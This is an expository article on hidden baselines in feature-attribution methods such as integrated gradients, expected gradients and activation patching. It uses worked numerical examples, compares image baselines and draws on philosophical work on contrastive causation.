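# Hidden Baselines in Attribution Methods and Single-Prompt Circuit Tracing

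## Attributions, baselines and counterfactuals

Attribution methods explain one output of a neural network by dividing it among the inputs (such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt) or internal components (such as single neurons) that produced it. Each input or component receives a number, called its *attribution*, that represents how much it contributed to that output. Researchers use attributions to check whether an image classifier's answer depends on the animal or on the grass behind it, and to trace which parts of a language model led to a particular word.

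Such a number needs a point of comparison. Crediting a pixel with 6 units of a score means comparing the actual pixel with something that might have stood in its place, called the *baseline*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among input features, write that every additive method requires a reference point "implicitly or explicitly". Many implementations use a vector of zeros. A *hidden baseline* is one that the method or its software fixes by default, so the user never has to choose it. The choice of baseline affects the resulting explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and they trace many such disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

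Hidden baselines are easiest to overlook in *contrast-free* methods, which their developers present as needing only the prompt or image being studied, without a second one for comparison.

### Dividing a sum

Take a model with two inputs, f = 3a + b, and run it at a = 2 and b = 3. The output is 9. Most people would divide it into 6 for a and 3 for b, and in doing so they compare the actual inputs with a = 0 and b = 0. Other baselines give other shares:

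| Baseline (a, b) | Output at the baseline | Difference to divide | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | 12 | −3 | −6 | 3 |

All the rows are correct. With the baseline (0, 0), the shares explain why the output is 9 rather than 0. With (2, 0), they explain why it is 9 rather than 6, and a gets a share of zero because its actual value equals its baseline value. With (4, 0), a gets a negative share because its actual value is lower than its baseline value.

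In each row the shares add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on the baseline. This property is called *completeness*. When the output on the baseline is zero, the difference equals the output, so the shares can be described as dividing up the output itself, without mentioning the baseline. That description no longer works if a constant is added, as in f = 3a + b + 4. The output is now 13, but the shares against (0, 0) are still 6 and 3. The remaining 4 is the output on the baseline and belongs to neither input.

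A *gradient* is the list of a function's slopes, one for each input. Each slope is how much the output changes per unit when that input alone changes a little. For f = 3a + b, the gradient is (3, 1) everywhere. A gradient requires no choice of baseline, but its entries are rates, not shares of a total. To turn the rate 3 into an amount, we multiply it by a distance; the 6 in the first row is 3 times the distance from 0 to 2. If the function is curved, the slope can change between the baseline and the input, so integrated gradients, the subject of the next section, adds up the slopes along a path from one to the other.

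### Inside a language model

Much of the later argument concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a *logit* for every token that could come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. An *activation* is any number the network computes on the way to the logits.

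At each token position the model maintains a long vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added. This sum partly resembles 3a + b with many more terms, which makes attribution tempting. The resemblance is incomplete for three reasons.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each position, a head computes a set of weights, called the *attention pattern*, over that position and the earlier ones. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions. Both the weights and the information depend on the prompt, so the head multiplies two quantities that vary with the text.

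Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies the function *ReLU*, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of ReLU is 1 above zero and 0 below. A neuron with z = −0.1 therefore has a gradient of zero, although a small increase in z would switch it on.

*Normalization* rescales the vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. In a simplified form that divides by the vector's length, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Changing the 3 to 0 gives (0, 4), which has length 4 and becomes (0, 1). The second entry's normalized value rises from 0.8 to 1, even though its original value is still 4, because the divisor fell from 5 to 4.

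Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers also train auxiliary networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that express a layer's activity in terms of a few active *features*. A feature is a learned direction or unit that is active on inputs that share a recognisable property. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes features in the small language model Pythia 70M that are active on particular numbers, on commas within lists of numbers, and on increasing sequences.

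### Ablation and activation patching

The direct way to measure what a component contributes is to change it and run the model again. *Ablation* removes the component's contribution, but another number must take its place. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a sample of ordinary text. A third variant uses the component's value on another input. In the model f = 3a + b with a = 2, zero ablation of a lowers the output by 6. If a averages 1.5 on ordinary data, mean ablation lowers it by 1.5. Mueller notes that researchers do not generally consider zero ablation principled, except for units whose default value is 0, such as sparse autoencoder features. The exception is reasonable because such a feature is off most of the time, but the method is still comparing the active feature with a chosen value, 0.

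*Activation patching* takes the replacement value from a second prompt, which the researcher writes for comparison. Mueller illustrates it with subject-verb agreement. The original prompt is "The manager", which should be followed by "is", and the second is "The managers", which should be followed by "are". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and stores one component's activation, then runs it on the original prompt with the stored activation in place of the component's own. The resulting change in the output is the component's *indirect effect*.

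*Attribution Patching*, by Nanda, gives a longer example using the language model GPT-2 Small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the correct next word is "John". Nanda runs the corrupted prompt and replaces the residual stream at one layer and one position with its value from the clean run. He repeats this for every layer and position, measuring how far each patch moves the answer back towards "Mary". In the early layers, the patch is effective at the second mention of the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effective position shifts to the last token of the prompt.

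The procedure finds only what distinguishes the two prompts. As Nanda points out, it doesn't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name. It also misses the parts of the circuit that track the positions of the names in the first clause, because the names appear in the same order in both prompts. Finding those parts would require a different pair of prompts.

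### Where a comparison can hide

Patching with a written pair of prompts makes one comparison explicit. An attribution can contain others, and the rest of the argument depends on distinguishing three of them: the value that replaces a component's own value, the parts of the model that the method holds fixed, and the output that is compared with the actual output.

The *replacement value* is the baseline in the ordinary sense, (0, 0) or (2, 0) in the table. In an ablation, it is the number the researcher writes into the slot.

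The *frozen parts* are those that keep the values they had on the prompt under study, even when other parts change. Suppose an attention head multiplies a value of 8 by a weight of 0.5 and outputs 4. If a method freezes the weight and uses a baseline of zero, it gives the value all 4 units of credit and gives none to the words that raised the weight to 0.5. Yet those words made a difference, because with a weight of 0.1 the output would have been 0.8. Freezing is attractive because it turns a product into a linear function whose terms add up exactly, but the method then describes a model whose weight stays at 0.5 whatever the prompt.

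Methods differ in how much they hold fixed. Ordinary activation patching keeps the prompt and all earlier activations fixed and recomputes the layers after the patch. Attribution patching, a faster approximation that Nanda proposes, multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by a gradient taken on the corrupted run, so two forward passes and one backward pass cover every component. Nanda estimates that this takes 30,000 times less computation when patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL. But the approximation considers a change in each activation "while holding everything else fixed", so it misses effects that appear only when several components change together.

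The *rival output* is easiest to see in Nanda's metric, the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. Let a stand for the evidence that some name comes next and b for the evidence that the name is Mary, and let the logits be 3a + b for Mary and 3a for John. At a = 2 and b = 3, with a baseline of (0, 0), Mary's logit divides into 6 from a and 3 from b. The difference between the logits divides into 0 and 3, because whatever favours both names equally cancels out. The table gives the same shares for the baseline (2, 0), so a reader cannot tell from the shares alone whether the baseline or the rival output removed a.

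Attributing only the logit for "Mary" can also mislead, because a large share can go to a component that raises every token's logit equally. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so such a component has no effect on the prediction. The probability of "Mary" depends on how far its logit is above or below those of the other tokens.

### Causes as differences

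Philosophers met the same problem in everyday causal claims. Suppose Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996), argues that the question of whether her moderate smoking caused the cancer is incomplete, because moderate smoking causes cancer compared with abstaining but prevents it compared with heavy smoking. The input a in the table changes sign in the same way when its baseline moves from 0 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) records a reply open to defenders of the traditional view, on which causation relates just a cause and an effect. They can say that one need only check whether the cancer would have occurred without the smoking. This test gives a definite answer, but it already uses abstaining as the baseline, since that is what "without the smoking"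 means.

Jonathan Schaffer's *Contrastive Causation* (2005) extended the idea to effects, giving causal claims the form "this rather than that causes this rather than that". An example from Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* shows why both contrasts matter. Someone sets a railway switch to the local track, and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting it to local rather than to a broken track caused them to arrive. Setting it to local rather than express did not cause them to arrive, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than swiftly. In the terms used above, the contrast for the cause is a replacement value and the contrast for the effect is a rival output.

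Interventionist accounts of causation, such as James Woodward's (2003), are centrally concerned with what to hold fixed. The basic idea, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm, so the two are correlated, but turning the barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The right kind of change is "surgical", meaning that it affects E only through C. Overwriting one activation in a network comes about as close to this ideal as any experiment can, but the experimenter still has to choose a value to write in.

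Steglich-Petersen (2016), in *A Reply to Céspedes' Defense of Causal Contrastivism*, argues that stipulating a contrast is not enough, because it matters what would actually have happened in place of the cause. In his example, Susan breaks a window by throwing a rock, but would have thrown a brick if she had not thrown the rock. On the contrastive account, her throwing the rock rather than walking away caused the window to shatter, because the glass would have survived had she walked away. Steglich-Petersen thinks this claim clashes with the fact that she would have thrown a brick. He concedes that the argument rests on intuitions his opponent does not share and needs support from a rival account of what "rather than" means.

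For networks, the objection counts against replacement values that a component would never take on any real input, but it is harder to say which values to use instead. Susan's habits and intentions make the brick the likely alternative. An activation, however, follows from the prompt, so we must choose another prompt before we can say what the activation would have been instead. Montminy and Russo (2015) limit the choice differently in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*. They hold that the circumstances of the case and general human norms fix the relevant alternatives, which always include the complete elimination of the event. Zero would then be a defensible default wherever it really amounts to absence.

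### What "needs no counterfactual" means

When researchers say that a method for studying language models needs no counterfactual, they usually mean that nobody has to write a second prompt. This is convenient because good pairs of prompts take a lot of work to design, many sentences have no natural counterpart, and comparing two prompts hides whatever they share, as with the names in Nanda's example.

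Some researchers reserve "counterfactual" for inputs whose correct answer differs from that of the original input. Mueller considers this too narrow and uses the word for any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, including the values substituted by zero and mean ablation. Zero ablation on a single prompt involves no counterfactual under the narrow definition, but under Mueller's it involves one for every component that was not already at zero. A method can therefore need no second prompt and still use a baseline. For example, crediting a with 6 units of 3a + b at the input (2, 3) requires no other input, but it compares a = 2 with a baseline of a = 0.

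## Integrated gradients and the black image

The slope at the actual input can be near zero even when the input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so slope times distance gives x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Image classifiers also flatten out. Once most of a dog is visible, making it slightly clearer barely changes the score. Integrated gradients (IG), the paper's proposed method, avoids this problem by averaging the slopes all the way from the baseline to the input.

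### The formula and the path

Let F be the network's output, x the actual input and x′ the baseline. IG moves from x′ to x in a straight line. At each point of the line, every input has covered the same fraction α of its total distance, so α = 0 is the baseline and α = 1 is the actual input. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope for input i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the change in input i. In the example above, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

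IG satisfies completeness, so the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues use completeness to check this approximation, and recommend taking more points if the attributions don't add up to the difference in output. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

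Other paths from x′ to x also satisfy completeness but can divide the total differently. For example, with the function min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller input on the straight line, so IG gives it the whole increase of 1. Changing one input at a time, in both possible orders, and averaging the results gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. They favour the straight line because it is the simplest path and because, they argue, it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

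Their uniqueness claims have not fully held up. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later papers supplied counterexamples, and they offer four sets of axioms that single out IG within a class of methods. But the axioms don't determine which baseline to use, because IG's properties hold for any baseline, as Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*.

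### One neuron, two baselines

If each input to the neuron f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is either 0 or 1, the output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. We run it at (1, 1).

With the baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (α, α), where the sum inside the ReLU is 2α − 1. This sum is negative on the first half of the line, so both slopes are 0 there, and both are 1 on the second half. Each slope averages 0.5 and each input changes by 1, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0.5.

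With the baseline (1, 0), the line passes through the points (1, α), where the sum inside the ReLU is α. This is positive everywhere after the baseline, so both slopes are 1. The second input changes by 1 and gets an attribution of 1, while the first gets 0 because it doesn't change.

In the earlier example of 3a + b, changing the baseline changed the total to be divided. Here the neuron outputs 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the total is 1 both times and only the division changes. Someone who saw only the second pair of attributions might conclude that x₁ was irrelevant, yet setting x₁ to 0 would bring the output down to 0. Because x₁ is already 1 in the baseline (1, 0), the attributions measure only what x₂ added.

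The neuron also shows how the completeness check works. Suppose we approximate the first line with five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slopes are 1 at three of them, so each input gets 0.6. The attributions add up to 1.2 although the output rose by only 1, so we need more points. We can't use the check to judge whether (0, 0) was a sensible baseline, because with enough points the sum comes out right for any baseline.

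### From an open choice to a default

The published formula for IG explicitly includes the baseline as x′, and Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as relative to a baseline input. They say that people who blame a cause implicitly have its absence in mind, and that the baseline models this absence.

They give two rules for choosing the baseline. The network's score on it should be close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the score itself, and the baseline should carry no signal. The first rule is not enough, because someone could make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The altered photograph would pass the first rule, but the attributions could reflect its peculiarities as well as the actual input's. The neuron above shows another limit of the first rule, since its output is exactly zero at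 both baselines.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. They acknowledge that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but prefer black partly because it may show edges more cleanly. For text, they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) with zeros. No actual text produces this input, but they report that it still works well because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

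The baseline is hidden when software supplies it, because a user can then produce a picture of "the important pixels" without learning what the method compared them with. The *Integrated Gradients* reference page for Captum, a library of attribution methods, lists the baseline as an optional argument that defaults to zero for every input. The page's example passes in an image and a target class but no baseline. DEEL's *integrated gradients* page for the Xplique library also gives a default baseline of 0.0, and the PnPXAI library from the OpenXAI project uses zeros by default.

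A baseline of zero is not always a black image. Many image pipelines subtract an average brightness from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation before the image reaches the network. If the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.225, a black pixel becomes −2, and zero represents a medium grey. Someone who applies IG to the processed image with the default baseline of zero is therefore using a grey image, perhaps while believing it is black.

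### Why black pixels get no credit

If a pixel and the baseline are both black, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, so the pixel's attribution is zero however steep the slopes are. Completeness still holds, so the other pixels' attributions sum to the entire difference in output.

A two-pixel image shows where the credit goes. Let a be the brightness of an object and b the brightness of the background, and let the detector be f = ReLU(b − a), which responds to dark objects on light backgrounds. For a black object on a white background, a = 0, b = 1 and the output is 1. A uniform baseline of any shade gives an output of 0, but the shares depend on the shade:

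| Baseline (a, b) | Output at the baseline | Share of the object | Share of the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients assigns attribution only to pixels that differ from the baseline. These are the background pixels when the baseline is black and the object pixels when it is white. The detector depends on the contrast between object and background, which neither attribution shows.

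Sturmfels and colleagues show the same effect in Inception V4, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the answer "killer whale". A baseline of any single colour gives no credit to pixels of that colour, even when they make up most of the object. Sturmfels and colleagues also imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient with a level of 0. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

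The baseline also affects the sign of an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries. Strictly, the negative attributions mean that brightening the interiors from black to their actual values lowered the score on balance along the path from baseline to photograph. A baseline brighter than the lesions would require darkening them instead, and could give different attributions.

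### Other images to start from

Sturmfels and colleagues compare black with four alternative baselines, each based on a different idea of what it means for a pixel to be missing.

| Baseline | How to construct it | What it treats as missing | Pixels it tends to undervalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Set every pixel to 0 | Light | Black ones |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to the end of the brightness range farther from its actual value | Nothing in particular, since the result resembles a crude negative of the image | None through the distance factor |
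| Blurred | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Fine detail | Those similar to their neighbours |
| Uniform | Draw each pixel at random from the full range | All knowledge of the pixel's value | Those that happen to match the random draw |
| Gaussian | Add random noise to each actual pixel | Exact knowledge of the pixel's value | Those where the added noise is small |

The maximum-distance baseline solves the problem of black pixels because every pixel differs from it. But Sturmfels and colleagues consider it too dependent on the original image to represent a lack of information. The blurred baseline matches a common intuition about not seeing something clearly, but a large, evenly coloured patch looks almost the same after blurring, so it gets little credit even if its colour identifies the object. The two random baselines avoid favouring any one colour, but they leave accidental gaps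 in the attributions wherever the noise resembles the image. Averaging over many random baselines reduces these gaps. The next section covers this approach, called expected gradients.

Looking at the resulting pictures doesn't show which baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the correct label, then trained a network on them. A simple edge detector produced convincing outlines of the digits, even though the network was relying on the corner.

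They therefore tested the baselines by removing pixels. For 1,000 correctly classified images, they ranked the pixels by the attributions from each baseline, replaced the highest-ranked ones, and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. A faster fall suggests a better ranking. They ran the test twice, once replacing the pixels with an average value and once with a blurred version of them. The uniform baseline and a baseline that draws on training images beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blurring. In a second test, they replaced a box around the centre of each attribution map. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps, possibly because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

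Sturmfels and colleagues leave open which baseline is best. They also defer to future work the question of whether the uniform baseline would have scored higher if uniform noise had filled the gaps.

### A test with three baselines

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that measures how much the choice matters. It proposes spectral integrated gradients (SIG), which keeps IG's endpoints but changes the path between them. SIG subtracts the baseline from the image and breaks the result into components by singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. It introduces the largest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. Kim and colleagues argue that IG's straight path introduces fine texture too early, which produces erratic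 slopes and speckled attributions.

Their main comparison uses a black baseline for both methods. In an appendix, they repeat the test with the classifier ResNet18 on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They use three baselines: a black image, an image filled with the average colour, and a blurred copy of the input. They also include guided IG, a third method, which changes the pixels with the smallest slopes at each step of its path. Higher scores are better.

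| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.078 |
| SIG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.032 |

Plain IG's score almost doubles when a blurred image replaces the black one, even though its path is unchanged. The ranking also changes, with SIG first for a black baseline, guided IG first for the average colour, and IG ahead of guided IG for a blurred image. SIG has the highest average and varies least, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that it is robust to the choice of baseline. That is a fair reading, but SIG's lead over IG shrinks from 0.189 with a black baseline to 0.010 with a blurred one. Much of the benefit of SIG's path seems to come from compensating for a poor baseline.

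This matters for the main comparison because the methods don't all start from the same image. Blur IG, for example, integrates from a heavily blurred image to a sharp one. It scores 0.3122 on ImageNet with ResNet18, against 0.1589 for IG with a black baseline. The appendix suggests that IG along a straight line from a blurred image achieves most of that increase, although the two results come from separate runs and the degree of blurring may differ.

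The score in the table, *DiffID*, is the insertion score minus the deletion score. In the deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels in order of their attributed importance and tracks the network's confidence. In the insertion test, the experimenter adds them in the same order. If the attributions are good, confidence falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. In the main comparison, IG scores 0.2560 on insertion and 0.0971 on deletion, so its DiffID is 0.1589. Kim and colleagues explain that taking the difference should cancel out biases that come from feeding the network altered images.

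### What fills the gaps

A deletion test is a form of ablation, so the values that replace the removed pixels are themselves a baseline. Kim and colleagues take the DiffID protocol from earlier papers and do not state which value fills the removed pixels or what the insertion test starts from. IG's rise from 0.1564 to 0.3036 is therefore hard to interpret. If the test blurs the removed pixels, part of the improvement may come from a match between the baseline and the fill, as in the experiment by Sturmfels and colleagues. A black fill would rule out that explanation.

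The two-pixel detector shows how strong the effect can be. The object is black, the background is white and the output is 1. If we fill removed pixels with black, removing the object changes nothing, while removing the background lowers the output to 0. This confirms the attributions from a black baseline, which gave everything to the background. If we fill with white, the results are reversed and confirm the attributions from a white baseline. With grey, either removal lowers the output by 0.5, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Because each fill value supports the baseline of the same colour, we can't use this test to choose a baseline.

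Other results from Kim and colleagues show that the ranking of methods depends on the removal protocol. They also ran a test called *ROAD*, which replaces removed pixels with computed values so that the outline of the removed area reveals less. Its score is the network's confidence when the least important pixels are removed first, minus its confidence when the most important are removed first. On ImageNet with ResNet18, SAMP, a method that searches for a path concentrating credit on few pixels, beats IG on DiffID by 0.2880 to 0.1589 but loses on ROAD by 0.1199 to 0.1511. The order also reverses for the two other classifiers they tested. ROAD differs from DiffID in more than its fill values, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, but one removal test is not enough to call an attribution method better.

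SIG does better than SAMP in this respect. It also beats IG on ROAD and in tests that remove no pixels. One of these is the *pointing game*, in which a method succeeds if its attributions point to the labelled object. With ResNet18, SIG succeeds on 67.6% of the images and IG on 55.8%. This supports the claim that SIG's maps are better focused, at least compared with IG using a black baseline. It is weaker evidence that they are more accurate, because a network can legitimately rely on the background. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of a butterfly in which the leaf also received credit.

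Retraining the network can also reduce the influence of the fill. In a test called *ROAR*, the experimenter replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every image of the dataset with average values and trains a new network on the result, so that it can learn to ignore the fill. Kim and colleagues find that removing the pixels SIG ranks highest causes the largest loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. But Sturmfels and colleagues describe a case in which such a test would mislead. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, a network uses only the first, and an attribution method correctly attributes the output to the first alone. Once the first feature is removed, the retrained network uses the second and loses little accuracy, so the correct attribution looks like a bad one.

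### The case for zero

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, agree that researchers neglect the baseline, but they defend an all-zero image as the most natural choice. They point out that people give a car's speed without saying that it is relative to the road, because everyone assumes it. They argue that people who describe an image likewise implicitly compare it with a completely black one. Their reason is that both people and networks work from pixel values, and the implicit reference for a pixel value is 0.

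Cui and Fan also reject the rule that the baseline's score should be near zero. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in an image and outputs a box and a class score for each. Given a black image, DETR still outputs boxes and scores. It would be almost impossible to find an image that makes every coordinate of a box zero, so they choose the baseline input first and accept whatever output it produces. They suggest that the near-zero rule seemed workable because IG's original examples were mostly classifiers, whose final step pushes the probabilities of unlikely classes close to zero.

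This part of their argument is convincing. Completeness doesn't require the baseline's output to be zero, and there is no special reason to treat a box coordinate of 0 as neutral. Cui and Fan also correctly qualify the result by saying that the attributions explain the difference between two outputs in terms of the difference between two inputs. They allow users to choose any other image as the baseline, provided those users interpret the attributions accordingly.

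The dark-pixel objection is harder for Cui and Fan to answer. They write that the difference between an image and a black image is essentially the image itself. This is true arithmetically, since x − 0 = x, but a pixel with the value 0 can still contribute to what the image shows. A person describing a killer whale would mention its black back, and a network can also use blackness as evidence, as the two-pixel detector does. Cui and Fan could reply that a black pixel doesn't differ from the baseline, so it deserves no share of the difference. That is correct for the question "why this image rather than a black one?", but this may not be what most users mean when they ask which pixels show the whale.

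The number 0 also has no fixed meaning for a network. We could store every image as a negative, with 0 for white and 1 for black, and adjust the network's first layer so that every output stayed the same. The "natural" baseline would then be white, and in the two-pixel example all the credit would move from the background to the object. (The section on gradient times input covers a similar change, adding a constant to every pixel.) The zero of an image format is a convention, unlike the road, which is a good default for measuring speed because drivers share it.

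Cui and Fan propose judging attributions by their *attribution error*, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output it should equal. On 1,194 photographs, their version of IG had an average error of 0.0286 for DETR's class probabilities when they attributed to features near the end of the network, and 0.2711 with features from an earlier stage. The measure uses no fill values and is a good test of whether the integral is accurate. But the error is zero in all three rows of the two-pixel table, so it can't show that black is a better baseline than white.

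Their practice of attributing to features inside the network, rather than to pixels, softens the objection. They run the black image through the first part of the network and use the resulting features as the baseline for the rest. In the two-pixel example, the contrast b − a could be such a feature. Its value is 1 for the actual image and 0 for the black one, so it gets full credit, and the credit no longer goes to the background alone. A feature computed only from black pixels would still have the same value in both images, so it would get no credit. This happens less often with deeper features, which usually depend on larger areas of the image, but it is also harder to tell from them which pixels mattered.

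Cui and Fan use the same procedure to find a hidden baseline in other methods. LayerCAM and ODAM, which highlight regions of an image by multiplying internal features by their gradients, implicitly compare those features with zero. Cui and Fan object that nobody can identify an image that would set all the features of that layer to zero. A black image may represent the absence of a whale poorly, but a user can look at it and run the network on it.

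## Averaged, neutral and generated baselines

Black images remain common baselines. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) proposes a new way of weighting the slopes along the path but still starts from a black image, "following standard practice". Other researchers have tried to make the choice less arbitrary by averaging over many baselines, specifying a neutral prediction instead of an input, or generating a separate baseline for each image. All of these methods still compare the input with something, though it can be harder to identify what it is.

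### Averaging over many references

Erion and colleagues introduced *expected gradients* (EG) in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). EG runs IG from many references, usually drawn from the training data, and averages the results:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here E is the average over references x′ from the dataset and over fractions α between 0 and 1. Drawing α at random replaces the integral in IG, so each sample needs only one gradient.

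By completeness, the attributions for each reference x′ add up to F(x) − F(x′). Their averages over all the references add up to F(x) − E[F(x′)], the output for x minus the average output over the references.

Erion and colleagues write that EG "eliminates a hyperparameter choice required by integrated gradients". The user no longer has to pick one baseline image, but someone still has to pick the dataset that baselines are sampled from. If the software samples from the training data automatically, that dataset is a hidden baseline.

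Averaging attributions over several references can make opposite effects cancel. For example, take f(x) = x at x = 0, with the references +1 and −1. From +1, the attribution is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. From −1, it is (0 + 1) × 1 = +1. The average is 0, even though the input differs from both references. In a roughly linear model, any typical value gets little attribution for the same reason. An average blood pressure reading would receive almost none, even if a higher or lower reading would have changed the diagnosis. Reporting the spread of the individual attributions alongside the average would reveal the cancellation.

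For a linear model, EG gives the same attributions as IG with a single baseline at the average input. If the slope is w, the average of w(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is w times the difference between xᵢ and the average reference value.

Averaging helps with black pixels. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, a black baseline gave all the credit to the white background, and a white baseline gave it all to the black object. Averaging over both baselines gives each pixel 0.5.

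However, the attributions depend on which images are in the dataset. Suppose nine out of ten references show the same black object on white, and the tenth is uniformly grey. Each pixel's attribution is 0 against the nine matching references and 0.5 against the grey one, so its average is 0.05. The attributions sum to 0.1, which is the image's output of 1 minus the references' average output of 0.9. With the grey reference alone, the same network and image would give attributions ten times as large.

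### Starting from a neutral prediction

Averaging the inputs first and using the result as a single baseline would take less computation, but *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) shows that the average input need not give the average output. In its example, f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, and both inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The output at the average input (0, 0) is 1, but the average output is 2. The square causes the gap. For instance, the x₁ values −1 and 1 average to 0, but their squared terms are 4 and 0, which average to 2.

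Hentschel argues that an attribution should explain why the model made its prediction rather than a *neutral* one, the best constant guess for someone who knows nothing about the case. When the model predicts a number, the neutral prediction is the average outcome, which is 2 in the example. Many different inputs give a prediction of 2, so Hentschel's method, canonical integrated gradients (CIG), averages IG over real data points whose predictions are close to the neutral value.

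At the input (3, 0), where the output is 4, Hentschel's formulas give these attributions:

| Reference | Average output at the reference | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All inputs (EG) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Inputs with a neutral prediction (CIG) | 2 | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

EG and CIG explain the same difference of 2 but divide it differently among the features. CIG gives x₂ an attribution of −0.44 even though x₂ has its average value, because x₂ averages 0.44 among the inputs with a neutral prediction. Fixing the neutral output therefore determines the sum of the attributions but not how much each feature receives.

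Somebody also has to choose the population that the neutral value comes from. Hentschel accepts that other questions need other references. To explain why a bank rejected a loan application rather than accepting it, we would compare it with accepted applications. To explain a newborn girl's predicted adult height, we might compare it with the average for girls.

On real data, these choices affect individual explanations more than overall rankings. Hentschel trained a network to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa, and found that the average importance of each feature under EG and CIG correlated at 0.996. Yet for roughly 17–20% of houses, the most important feature changed when EG or the average input replaced CIG. For images of handwritten digits, EG and CIG agreed on the most important pixel only about 55% of the time. These figures measure agreement between methods, so we can't use them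 to judge which one better describes the network.

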